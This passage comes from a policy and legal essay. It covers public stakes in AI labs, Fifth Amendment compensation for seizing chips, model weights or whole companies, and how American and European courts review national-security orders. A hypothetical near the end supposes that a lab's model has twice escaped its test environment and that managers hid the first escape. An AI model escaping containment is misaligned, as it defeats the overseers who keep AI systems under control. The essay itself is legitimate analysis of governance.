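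The bill had no number when Sanders released it. Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities. Trump could veto it, although he has said that his voters' economic views and those of Sanders "aren't that far apart".

Trump's own idea is much vaguer. On 5 June 2026 he said his team would "look into" giving the public a stake in AI companies, according to *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). When TIME later asked whether the government might invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In November he said it was "probably not too late" for a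 stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, but Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) found no decision or earlier talks.

OpenAI has gone further than the other labs in proposing public stakes in AI. In April it proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI growth, according to Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (2026). The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company and wanted other American labs to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was later seeking, 5% would be worth $70 billion. Anthropic had reportedly held no such talks.

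OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake may not be entirely voluntary. CTV News notes that the company had delayed a wide model release at the administration's request and might hope to improve relations. A gift to an official with power over a company's next product is hard to distinguish from a payment for lenient treatment. The offer's stated purpose is to share wealth, so it doesn't rest on security grounds. The stakes that governments have taken in Intel, MP Materials and U.S. Steel do have a plausible security purpose, because the armed forces need chips, magnets and steel.

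### Owner and regulator at once

A government with shares in a lab would make money when the lab grew. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. An official who delayed a dangerous model could reduce the value of that stake. The US government already receives a share of some AI chip sales to China that require its license, so its security decisions about those sales also affect its revenue.

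The state might also favour a lab it partly owns over others. In June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend Fable 5. If the state had owned 5% of OpenAI at the time, the order would have helped its investment by restricting a rival, even if every official had acted honestly. Procurement raises the same problem. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, cited by the Cato Institute, asks who gets the contract if the Pentagon owns shares in one supplier and a competitor offers a better price.

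A less visible danger is that officials could steer what a model tells its users. A state-appointed director could press for favourable treatment of government policy, and outsiders would struggle to detect a small change in millions of answers. Customers may suspect interference even if none occurs. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted by Buntz, predicts that nobody will trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government. His forecast is too strong, but Intel, which earned 76% of its 2024 revenue abroad, did warn investors about the risk to its foreign sales.

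Non-voting shares are one possible answer because they would stop officials from choosing directors, but the state would still profit from light regulation and could still put pressure on the company through licences and contracts. Equal stakes in every lab, as OpenAI suggested, would remove the reason to favour one lab over another, but the state would still have a reason to regulate all of them lightly.

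An independent fund would put more distance between the shareholder and the regulator. Under Sanders's bill, commissioners would serve five-year terms, no more than four of the seven could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has recently narrowed Congress's power to limit removals, so that protection might not survive. The fund would also appoint directors at competing labs, all with the same official goals. The bill forbids these directors to coordinate competitors, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. The bill would also make enforcement harder by protecting directors from legal challenge when they pursue the official goals against the company's financial interests.

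Publication is simpler and would work with any kind of stake. The bill would make the commission publish its votes at least every quarter. Golden shares need a similar rule for vetoes. It should also cover threats to veto, because a company that gives in to an informal threat leaves no formal decision to publish. Some details about model weights or military work would have to stay secret, but the state could still disclose that it had intervened and explain its reasons to a congressional committee.

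Press would allow equity stakes only where markets have failed and existing tools have not solved the problem. Frontier labs would rarely qualify, because private investors are eager to fund them. A stake in a secure data centre built for military use would be easier to justify, because no commercial customers would pay for it.

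## Compensation for compute, weights and whole companies

A government that buys shares from a willing company pays an agreed price. If the owner refuses to sell, a court may have to set the price. The Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". An AI company seeking compensation must therefore show that the government took its property and prove what the property was worth. Some measures do not count as takings even if they would cause a lab large financial losses.

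### When the government must pay

Physical possession is the clearest case of a taking. When the U.S. government seized most of the country's coal mines in May 1943 to avert a strike, it put up signs reading "United States Property!" In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a taking, even though the company's own officials still ran the mine as government agents. The government would also owe compensation if a president seized a data centre and left the operator's engineers in charge.

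The justices disagreed about operating losses. The mine lost $36,128.96 under government control, and a lower court had awarded the company $2,241.26, mainly for wage increases ordered by the War Labor Board. The Supreme Court upheld the award 5 to 4. Four justices in the majority thought the government should bear the losses of any business it runs. Under that rule, if the state took over a lab spending billions more than it earned, taxpayers would bear the whole deficit. Justice Stanley Reed, the fifth vote, would have charged the government only for losses that its own acts caused. His opinion is the safer guide because there was no majority without him.

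The government's destruction of private property normally counts as a taking, except in war. As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army blew up oil terminals to keep them out of enemy hands. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing. The same reasoning could cover model weights that soldiers erase before an invading army arrives. Whether it would cover a peacetime order to destroy a model its developers could no longer control is much less clear. The government would argue that nobody has a right to keep a public danger, and the lab would reply that *Caltex* concerned destruction on a battlefield.

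An order to supply is usually not a taking, since the government pays for what it orders. The disputes are about losses the order causes indirectly. In *Atwater & Co. v. United States* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court found no taking where a coal company lost money because a wartime pooling scheme credited it late while prices fell. A cloud company required to serve the Pentagon first would probably have to absorb similar losses.

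The cloud company's customers would also have weak claims to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output, and a buyer with a valuable contract for that steel received no compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A lab that buys computing time could lose for the same reason, but one that leases specific machines has a stronger claim because the lease gives it a property right of its own.

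A company would have a stronger case if officials forced it to sell well below the market price. But if Congress has already capped prices, a court may treat the capped price as just compensation. In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), the Supreme Court did so for pepper the army had requisitioned.

The law treats a ban on release as taking even less from the owner. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered non-essential gold mines to close, to free equipment and workers for the war, but it did not occupy the mines. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the owners' claims in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). A lab that may not release a model still has the weights and can use them internally, so a claim over something like the 18-day suspension of Fable 5 would probably fail. The owner would have a stronger claim against a permanent ban that left the model with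 no lawful use. Since a ban usually costs the government nothing, officials may choose it even when paying to use the model would harm the owner less.

The government may also take property first and pay later. If a statute authorised the taking, the owner can usually sue only for money, but a court can block an unauthorised seizure with an injunction, as in *Youngstown*.

### How courts set the sum

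Compensation is usually the market value on the date of the taking, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For temporary use it is rent, but the amount depends on which kind of rent is used. In 1942 the government took a Chicago warehouse for a year from General Motors, which held a 20-year lease. A jury awarded $38,597.86, roughly the long-term rent for bare floor space. General Motors offered to prove that it had spent more than $46,000 on moving its goods and lost fixtures worth more than $31,000, and it still owed its landlord about $40,000.

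In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that compensation should be the rent a long-term tenant would charge a temporary occupier. Moving costs could help prove that rent, and the government had to pay separately for ruined fixtures. General Motors could not recover lost profits or goodwill.

The U.S. Supreme Court allowed compensation for some goodwill as an exception in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army had taken over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the owners had no other plant from which to serve their customers. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the government had in effect taken the customer relationships as well. It didn't matter that the Army never used them, because compensation depended on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. The owner still had to prove with solid evidence that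 a buyer would have paid for those relationships.

Emergencies also push up prices, sometimes because of the government's own buying. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Cors* (1949) concerned a worn-out steam tug that its owner had bought for $2,875 and repaired. When the government requisitioned the tug in October 1942, its market value was $15,500, including a wartime increase of $5,000. The Court held that the government need not pay for any increase caused by its own special demand, which the Court called "hold-up value", but must pay for increases with other causes, such as general inflation. This exception covered only the government's demand in the particular market, so a shortage of cargo ships would not reduce what it owed for a rowboat.

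The rule is fair but hard to apply. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the U.S. Court of Claims to work out the deduction, because nobody had separated the government's demand from the growth in harbour traffic. Chief Judge Jones dissented in part in *Cors v. United States*. He thought it wrong to deduct nothing merely because the facts did not allow "mathematical accuracy", which implies that the majority made no deduction.

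The judges in *Cors* could not divide $5,000 of one tug's price between government demand and other causes, and doing the same for AI will be much harder. The American government buys AI services, subsidises chip factories and approves chip exports, while private companies compete for the same machines. Under *Cors*, courts do not deduct the effect of other governments' demand from the price. It is also unclear whether the "particular market" is one type of chip, all AI chips or computing in general. The result in *Cors* suggests that a government that cannot prove how much of a price rise it caused may have to pay the whole price.

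### 100,000 chips for 90 days

If the government took 100,000 chips for 90 days, it would take 216 million chip-hours, worth $432 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Market rents in 2026 were higher. Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية* cites prices from the data company Silicon Data for Nvidia's H100 chip and the newer B200. The cloud company Nebius raised its prices for on-demand chips on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

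| Basis for the rent | Price per chip-hour | Bill for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $2.00 | $432 million |
| H100, Silicon Data | $2.77 | $598 million |
| H100, Nebius on demand | $4.50 | $972 million |
| B200, Silicon Data | $5.86 | $1.27 billion |
| B200, Nebius on demand | $8.50 | $1.84 billion |

An on-demand list price is a poor guide to the price of 100,000 chips, because large customers negotiate. The government would prefer to cite older long-term contracts. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reports that customers who signed at fixed prices in the previous two years were paying less than the going rate. But under *General Motors*, a long-term rent is only evidence of value, so the owner could claim the current price of a 90-day hire.

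Proving that price is difficult because most deals are private. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, described compute pricing as fragmented and opaque, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives* (2026). The exchange operator CME planned to list futures on chip rents on 5 October, which would have created a public reference price, according to *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026). But *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that the contracts would not have regulatory approval by then.

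On 3 December, Compute Desk (2026) announced the first compute futures on an EU-regulated trading venue. The futures are based on its indexes of private deals for bulk, reserved capacity, and such deals resemble a requisition more closely than on-demand hire does. The company has a commercial interest in promoting its indexes.

Price data from different companies can also disagree widely. Silicon Data found that B200 rents rose roughly 10% to 20% between January and August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 120% rise since January, using data from Ornn. Each side in a lawsuit could therefore find an expert whose figures support its case.

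The deduction under *Cors* depends on how much of the price rise the government's own demand caused. Silicon Data's H100 price was just under $2 in January. The deduction would be about $166 million if government demand had caused all of the increase to $2.77, and about $17 million if it had caused a tenth.

The owner's other losses are harder to recover. The amounts below are invented to show how the rules work.

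| Loss | Assumed amount | Can the company recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving customers' data out and restoring the service later | $15 million | Indirectly, as evidence for a higher rent |
| Damage to chips beyond normal wear | $25 million | Yes, in addition to the rent |
| Customers who leave the cloud company for good | $200 million | Only if it had no other way to serve them and can prove what a buyer would have paid for their business |
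| Delay to a lab's next model | $300 million | Probably not |

At the H100 index price, the companies have a good chance of recovering about $638 million for rent, moving costs and damage, out of a total loss of about $1.14 billion. A cloud company with several data centres would struggle to recover the $200 million because, unlike the laundry in Omaha, it could serve its customers from another site.

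The lab would have a better claim to compensation if officials erased its partly trained weights, since that would destroy property. Officials can easily avoid this by letting the lab save a copy before they take over the machines.

Contracts also affect how the parties divide compensation. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court awarded nothing to a tenant whose lease ended automatically when the government took the building. A data centre tenant with a similar clause in its lease could lose its share of the compensation to the landlord.

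### The price of a whole company

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. In September, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If a court accepted both figures, the government would owe about $548 billion more for a takeover in September than for one in March, an increase averaging about $3 billion a day.

Neither figure is a reliable price for the whole company. A funding round sets the price of a limited number of new shares, which often carry special rights, and the September figure was only a target. The court would have to make what *Kimball Laundry* calls "a guess, as well informed as possible".

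The prospect of a takeover would also distort the price of an AI lab's shares. Investors might pay more if they expected a generous buyout, or sell if they feared a cheap one. Under *Cors*, compensation excludes any increase caused by the prospect of a taking. Federal law requires agencies buying land to ignore both such increases and such decreases, but no similar law covers shares in an AI lab. Congress should apply the land rule to companies, because officials could otherwise threaten to take over a lab, wait for its value to fall and then take it cheaply.

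A lab's price includes the value of its staff and expected growth. The government would have to pay that price even if many researchers left soon after the takeover. A lab close to bankruptcy could expect far less compensation, as the AIG case suggests.

An award on this scale would also raise a problem of democratic control. The Treasury can pay most court judgments against the United States from a permanent fund, without a new vote in Congress. A president with broad statutory power to seize property could therefore take a lab and leave taxpayers with a bill Congress never approved. A law on AI seizures could cap the value of property the president may take without a further vote.

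### Copied weights

If officials copy a lab's weights, the lab still has a working model, so the government might argue that it took nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* is a strong answer. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency pesticide safety data that cost more than $23.6 million to develop. A law let the agency use the data in assessing competitors' products and disclose much of it to the public.

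In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets that state law recognises as property. The right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret, so it did not matter that Monsanto could still use its data. The same reasoning should apply to copied model weights.

But Monsanto had a possible claim only for data it submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the law explicitly guaranteed confidentiality. Before then, it had no such guarantee. Afterwards, the law set out how the agency could use the data, and Monsanto chose to submit it in return for permission to sell its products. A lab should therefore get an explicit legal guarantee of confidentiality before it gives its weights to government testers.

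Congress might try to avoid paying by requiring every lab to hand over a copy of each model's weights before releasing it. *Monsanto* supports such a condition if it is rationally related to a legitimate public interest. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to let the government demand part of a farmer's raisin crop as a condition of selling the rest, distinguishing raisins from the dangerous pesticides in *Monsanto*. A model that can break into computer networks looks more like a pesticide, but the government would struggle to argue this about every chatbot.

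How much the government has taken by copying a lab's weights depends on what it does with the copy. One way to measure the loss is to compare the price of the weights before and after. Suppose a buyer would pay $5 billion for weights that nobody else has, but $4.8 billion if the government also had a secure copy for its own use. The lab has lost $200 million, much as if it had sold the government a licence. If the government gives the copy to a competitor and the price falls to $1 billion, the loss is $4 billion. Publishing the weights could destroy almost the entire $5 billion. These figures are invented, and real prices would fall quickly as newer models appeared.

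Compensation for an accidental leak is harder to win because American courts generally distinguish careless damage from a taking. A law that lets officials copy weights should therefore make the government pay for a leak from its own copy, whether or not anyone was careless. That would also give officials a reason to guard the copy.

### Europe and foreign investors

European human rights law gives governments more freedom to decide how much to pay. The European Convention on Human Rights protects possessions but does not expressly require compensation. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), former owners of aircraft and shipbuilding companies complained that Britain had paid them far too little when it nationalised the companies in 1977. Parliament had based the price on the value of their shares in the six months to February 1974, without allowing for later growth or inflation.

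The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. The payment must be reasonably related to the property's value, but a state may pay less than the full market price to pursue aims such as economic reform. Judges will accept the legislature's choice unless it is manifestly without reasonable foundation. An early valuation date can keep speculation about a takeover out of the price, but it also deprives owners of genuine growth. On OpenAI's figures, a law that set the valuation date in March would save the state $548 billion.

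Britain used a harsher method for Northern Rock, a bank that had survived on emergency public loans before its nationalisation in February 2008. The law required the valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn its support and that the bank was in administration, a form of insolvency. The valuer concluded that the shares were worth nothing. Shareholders argued that the bank still had more assets than debts, but they lost in the English courts, and in 2012 the European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint as manifestly ill-founded.

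*Cors* excludes from compensation only the price increase caused by the state's own demand, whereas the Northern Rock rule excluded the value of the support that kept the company in business. The Northern Rock rule could suit a failing lab that relied on public loan guarantees, but it would be unfair to a healthy lab that merely had the government as a customer.

Foreign shareholders may also have a claim under an investment treaty, which can let them take a government to international arbitration. These treaties typically require compensation at fair market value, measured immediately before the taking or before news of it became public. They don't normally allow the discount that *Lithgow* accepted. Shareholders can often claim for their own losses even if the company does not sue, an option AIG's shareholders lacked in the American courts.

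Only some foreign investors have this protection. China has investment treaties with Britain and the Netherlands, so the Chinese owners of British Steel and Nexperia could try to bring claims under them. The United States has no treaty with Japan that would let SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, bring such a claim. It has no such treaty with Britain either, so an American cloud company would normally have to rely on British courts and the European Convention on Human Rights if the British government seized its data centre.

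Many treaties also have a security exception, which tribunals may read narrowly. In 2011 India cancelled a satellite contract with the company Devas, partly because it wanted the radio frequencies for its armed forces. In 2016 a tribunal majority held that the exception covered 60% of the frequencies, so India owed compensation for the other 40%. The tribunal in a separate case brought by Deutsche Telekom rejected the security defence entirely because India had not shown that the cancellation was necessary. A government that takes 100,000 chips but needs only 60,000 for defence might therefore have to pay foreign investors for the other 40,000.

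## How courts review a security finding and how emergency powers end

An owner who would rather keep the company than take the compensation has to persuade a judge that the order was unlawful. A court can ask four questions about a security finding:

1. Does the statute cover this act and this asset?
2. Did officials follow a fair procedure?
3. Does the evidence support the finding?
4. Would a lesser measure do?

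Judges often defer to officials, accepting their judgement because they think the officials are better placed to make it. American judges tend to defer least on the first two questions and most on the last. European Union law makes the last question part of every case.

### Ralls and the right to reply

In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two executives of a Chinese manufacturer, bought wind farm projects in Oregon near a US Navy site. President Obama ordered it to sell them, and Ralls sued. *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, is the main American ruling on fair procedure in such cases.

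The statute on foreign takeovers bars judges from reviewing the president's decision, so the court could not consider whether the wind farms were dangerous. But it held that Congress had not clearly barred constitutional claims about the process that led to the decision. Ralls had a right to know what the government planned, to see the unclassified evidence and to rebut it. Ralls had met officials and given them its own evidence, but that was not enough because they had not told it what their concerns were. The court required these steps even though it did not know whether a reply would have changed the president's mind.

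The government later produced unclassified documents, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*, and the two sides settled in 2015. The law firm Debevoise doubted in *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) that the ruling would help many foreign buyers, because most of them notify the government before a deal closes, when their property rights are still contingent. The owners of a domestic lab would not face this limit, because they would already hold their shares when the government acted.

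A right to reply would probably be more useful to a frontier lab than to a wind farm company, because the lab often understands its model better than officials do. This could be true even if the president can ignore the reply. Anthropic showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, but only after the Commerce Department had suspended Fable 5. In a genuine emergency, however, American courts let the government act first and hear the owner afterwards.

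### Xiaomi and the two-page memo

The Pentagon did worse in a case that depended on evidence. In January 2021 it listed Xiaomi, the Chinese smartphone maker, as a "Communist Chinese military company". The listing would have barred Americans from buying Xiaomi's shares from 15 March and required them to sell their existing holdings within a year. The company's market value fell by about $10 billion in a month. On 12 March, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the listing in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021).

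Contreras accepted that courts owe extra deference in national security cases, but he found that the Pentagon had probably broken the law in three ways. In its two-page memo, the Pentagon misquoted the statute, stated two facts and concluded that Xiaomi met the criteria without explaining how the facts showed this. It had also misread the statute, which covers companies "affiliated with" the Chinese military or a government ministry. The Pentagon argued that a common purpose was enough, but Contreras held that the phrase means effective control or common ownership.

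The evidence was just as weak. The Pentagon relied on Xiaomi's plan to invest in 5G and AI, and on a state award to its founder, Lei Jun, for building "Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". But Xiaomi's competitors also sold phones with 5G and AI features, and more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the maker of a chili sauce. Contreras worried that the Pentagon's reasoning would let it list any Chinese company whose technology had a military use. The same objection applies to a finding that a lab threatens national security merely because its model could help an army.

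The Pentagon dropped the listing in May. The same month, Contreras suspended Luokung's listing in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. But these victories depended on the wording of the statute. Congress replaced that statute with one that also covers companies contributing to China's fusion of military and civilian industry, and in 2025 another judge on the same court upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI.

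The grounds for challenging a security finding also depend on who made it. Xiaomi won under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unreasonable decisions by federal agencies. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the Act. If a statute let the president personally put a lab under public control, the lab could still argue that he had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it could not use the Act to challenge his explanation and evidence, as Xiaomi did with the agency's.

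### TikTok and the judgement of Congress

In 2020 President Trump tried to ban TikTok under his emergency powers, but federal courts blocked the bans because the statute granting those powers did not allow them. In 2024 Congress passed a law that named TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, and gave them 270 days to separate. Because Congress had now authorized a ban, TikTok and its users argued instead that the law violated their right to free speech. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

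TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data because China had better ways to spy. The Court gave the government's "informed judgment" substantial respect. It accepted Congress's reasonable inference from substantial evidence and did not require proof that China had ever demanded the data.

The Court was equally deferential about alternatives. TikTok proposed disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and a security agreement that ByteDance had spent two years negotiating with officials. The Court held that the government did not have to choose the least restrictive measure, only one that was "not substantially broader than necessary". It applied this standard because free speech might be at stake. A lab that complained only about the loss of its property could expect the government to face an even less demanding test.

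A domestic lab's better argument is that the TikTok ruling should not extend to it. The Court stressed that the ruling was narrow and that a foreign adversary could control TikTok. It also decided the case only two weeks after the last briefs.

After the ruling, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the law, so TikTok stayed available through 2025. The delay makes it harder to believe that the threat was urgent, though it doesn't prove that Congress invented it.

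| Case | Statute | Procedure | Evidence | Lesser measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ralls* | Not at issue on appeal | Examined closely; the government lost | Congress had barred review | Congress had barred review |
| *Xiaomi* | Examined closely; the government lost | Not decided, though the judge had serious concerns | Examined closely; the government lost | Not at issue |
| *TikTok* | Not in dispute | Not at issue | A reasonable inference was enough | The government had wide latitude |

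Congress can tell judges to consider alternatives, but that doesn't guarantee close scrutiny. Both courts that ruled on Anthropic's exclusion had to apply such a requirement, and they disagreed about whether the Pentagon had met it.

### The necessity test in European Union law

EU law protects companies' freedom to invest and set up business across member states' borders. A member state may restrict that freedom for reasons of public security, but the EU Court of Justice decides what counts as public security and whether the restriction goes too far.

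*Campus Oil* (1984) concerned an Irish order that importers buy up to 35% of their petroleum products from a state-owned refinery at government-set prices. The Court accepted the security argument because a country's institutions, essential services and even the survival of its people depend on oil. But Ireland could require these purchases only if no less restrictive measure would work, and only in the amount needed to keep the refinery available for a crisis. A government that made companies rent time in a public data centre to keep it running for emergencies would face nearly the same test.

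*Église de scientologie* (2000) concerned a French rule that required foreign investors to get permission for any investment that might threaten public security. The Court objected that investors could not tell when the rule applied to them. It also set the standard that later cases use, under which a government must show "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society" and a purely economic aim never qualifies.

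Golden shares can pass this test if the state limits them carefully. In *Commission v. Belgium* (2002), the Court upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. The minister could oppose the sale of pipelines and certain decisions that went against national energy policy, but had to do so within strict time limits and give reasons, and a court could review the decision. The companies did not need advance approval. On the same day, the Court struck down France's golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine, which required advance approval of large share purchases without precise criteria. The American government's golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto a change of the company's name, would be hard to defend under the Belgian ruling, but a veto over the transfer of model weights abroad would have a much better chance.

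In the most recent case in this line, Hungary stopped Xella, a maker of building materials, from buying a quarry because Xella's ownership ran through Germany and Luxembourg to a company in Bermuda. The minister feared for the regional supply of gravel, sand and clay. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-106/22* (2023) rejected this argument because supplying builders is not a fundamental interest of society, unlike the supply of petroleum, telecommunications and energy, and because the purchase did not pose a serious enough threat. Mondaq's *Impact of the First CJEU FDI Regulation Judgment* concludes that states may still define their own security aims, as long as their measures are appropriate and necessary.

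The Court has not decided whether AI compute is more like telecommunications or gravel. I think the answer should depend on what the compute is used for. If hospitals and payment systems would stop without a data centre, its supply resembles the supply of energy. A cluster that trains a new chatbot is important to its owner and perhaps to the national economy, but an economic interest is not enough to support a security finding.

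These rules apply only where there is a cross-border element. Xella was a Hungarian company buying another Hungarian company, but EU law applied because Xella had a German parent. A lab whose owners all live in one member state would probably have to rely on that country's constitution and on the European Convention on Human Rights.

### The wide margin under the European Convention

The European Court of Human Rights applies a less demanding test. In *James v. United Kingdom* (1986), trustees of the Duke of Westminster's estate challenged a law that let long-term tenants buy their houses from the landlord. The court rejected their argument that Britain should have to show that no milder reform would work. A measure must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights, but the existence of an alternative doesn't make it unlawful. The court allows states the same wide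 margin on compensation.

The Strasbourg court is stricter when the owner never gets a proper hearing. Bulgaria's central bank withdrew Capital Bank's licence in 1997 because it considered the bank insolvent, and the courts that wound up the bank treated that finding as binding. In *Capital Bank AD v. Bulgaria* (2005), the Strasbourg court found a violation because no independent judge had examined whether the bank was insolvent. A law that made a minister's finding about an AI lab conclusive in court would be open to the same objection, even if the finding was correct.

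### The security exception in trade law

Governments have also claimed the right to judge their own security needs in trade disputes. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or "other emergency in international relations". Russia invoked the article when Ukraine complained about limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail. Russia argued that a WTO panel had no power to review its use of the article, and the United States agreed.

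In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel decided that the exception is partly reviewable. A panel can check whether there is a war or an emergency, because that is an objective fact. The state decides for itself what its essential security interests are and which measures are necessary, but it must act in good faith, and the measures must be plausibly connected to the emergency. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been in a state of emergency since 2014.

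Other panels used the same approach in 2022 to reject the steel and aluminium tariffs of Trump's first term. They found that a worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency in international relations. The United States refused to accept the rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer has any members, so the cases stalled.

Only governments can bring these cases, so the exception matters most when one state cuts off another's supply of chips or cloud services. It does not help a lab in dispute with its own government, but it does show that a court can check whether an emergency exists while leaving the choice of response to the state.

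### Evidence the company cannot see

Security findings often depend on intelligence that the government won't show the company. American courts commonly let officials show it to the judge alone, and *Ralls* confirms that due process doesn't require the government to disclose classified material. The judge then hears only the government's account of the most important facts, and the company can't point out mistakes in it. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which excludes the evidence and may end the case.

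One option is to decide the case without the secret evidence, but then the government can win only if its public case is strong enough. In the TikTok case, the government filed classified material, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the public record without considering it. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this. He thought there might be a fair way to handle secret evidence and suggested that Congress, or the committee that writes the rules of court, might look for one.

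American criminal courts have a partial solution. Under a 1980 law, a judge can let prosecutors replace a classified document with an unclassified summary if the defendant can still make a proper defence. Security-cleared lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay have also read classified evidence, although they could not discuss it with their clients. No general law provides either arrangement for a company that sues over a security order.

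Britain went further with the Justice and Security Act 2013, which lets judges in civil cases hold closed hearings that exclude the company and its own lawyers. A security-cleared special advocate argues the company's side. After seeing the secret evidence, the advocate needs permission to speak to the company about the case, and so may be unable to ask whether a damaging document has an innocent explanation.

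European courts try to reduce that unfairness by requiring some disclosure. In *A v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that detained terrorism suspects must know enough about the allegations to give their special advocates useful instructions. In *ZZ* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that Britain must tell a man it had barred from the country at least the essence of its reasons. Both cases concerned individuals, and an AI company might be entitled to less disclosure.

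AI makes secret evidence harder to assess. The evidence may be a test that shows how to get around a model's safeguards, which attackers could copy, or it may come from a rival lab. A special advocate with no technical training could not tell how much such a test proves, so the court would need an engineer with a security clearance, preferably one who knows the model. Labs that work for the armed forces are likely to have some cleared staff already, so a court could let one of these employees see the test on condition of secrecy.

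### One trusteeship under both systems

Suppose the United States and an EU country pass identical laws that let a minister, or a cabinet secretary in the United States, put an AI lab under a trustee for six months if its work seriously endangers national security. In both countries, officials find that a lab's newest model has twice escaped from its test environment. The lab offers to suspend training and admit inspectors, but the minister or secretary appoints a trustee, relying partly on classified intelligence. In the EU case, a company from another member state controls the lab.

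| Question | American court | EU test | European Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the order? | Yes | Yes, if its criteria are clear enough | Yes, if its effects are foreseeable |
| Was the procedure fair? | The lab must see the unclassified evidence and be able to reply | The lab must learn the essential reasons and have access to a court | An independent judge must be able to test the finding |
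| Is the threat real? | The minister needs substantial evidence and a reasoned explanation | It must be genuine, serious and aimed at a fundamental interest | The state has a wide margin |
| Was the lab's offer enough? | The minister probably doesn't have to prove that it wasn't | The minister must show why it wasn't | Relevant, but not decisive |
| Likely result | The trusteeship stands | The trusteeship falls unless inspection would fail | The trusteeship stands |

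The two escapes are good evidence of danger, so the order would probably survive the first three questions everywhere. Courts would differ over the lab's offer. An American judge could uphold the trusteeship without deciding whether inspectors would have been enough, because this law contains no necessity test. A court applying the EU test would have to decide that question, but the minister could still win by showing, for instance, that the managers had hidden the first escape, since inspectors depend on honest managers. German courts might reach the same result under national law, because the Rosneft ruling treated necessity as part of the test for trusteeship.

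EU and American courts would differ more if the minister's real aim was to help the country win a commercial AI race. The EU test excludes purely economic aims, but an American judge might accept technological leadership as part of national security, particularly if Congress had written it into the statute.

But the stricter test may come too late. National courts can refer questions of EU law to the EU Court of Justice, which typically takes more than a year to answer. By then the trusteeship would have run its six months, unless a national judge had suspended it.

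### Emergencies that presidents renew

If courts are slow or deferential, an expiry date matters more. In the United States, many special powers depend on a national emergency, and the National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how such an emergency begins and ends. Congress passed it after a Senate committee found that four old emergencies were still in force, one of them from 1933.

The president declares an emergency by proclamation and must specify which statutory powers he intends to use. The Act doesn't define an emergency. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, which he can do any number of times. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and it is still in force because every later president has renewed it.

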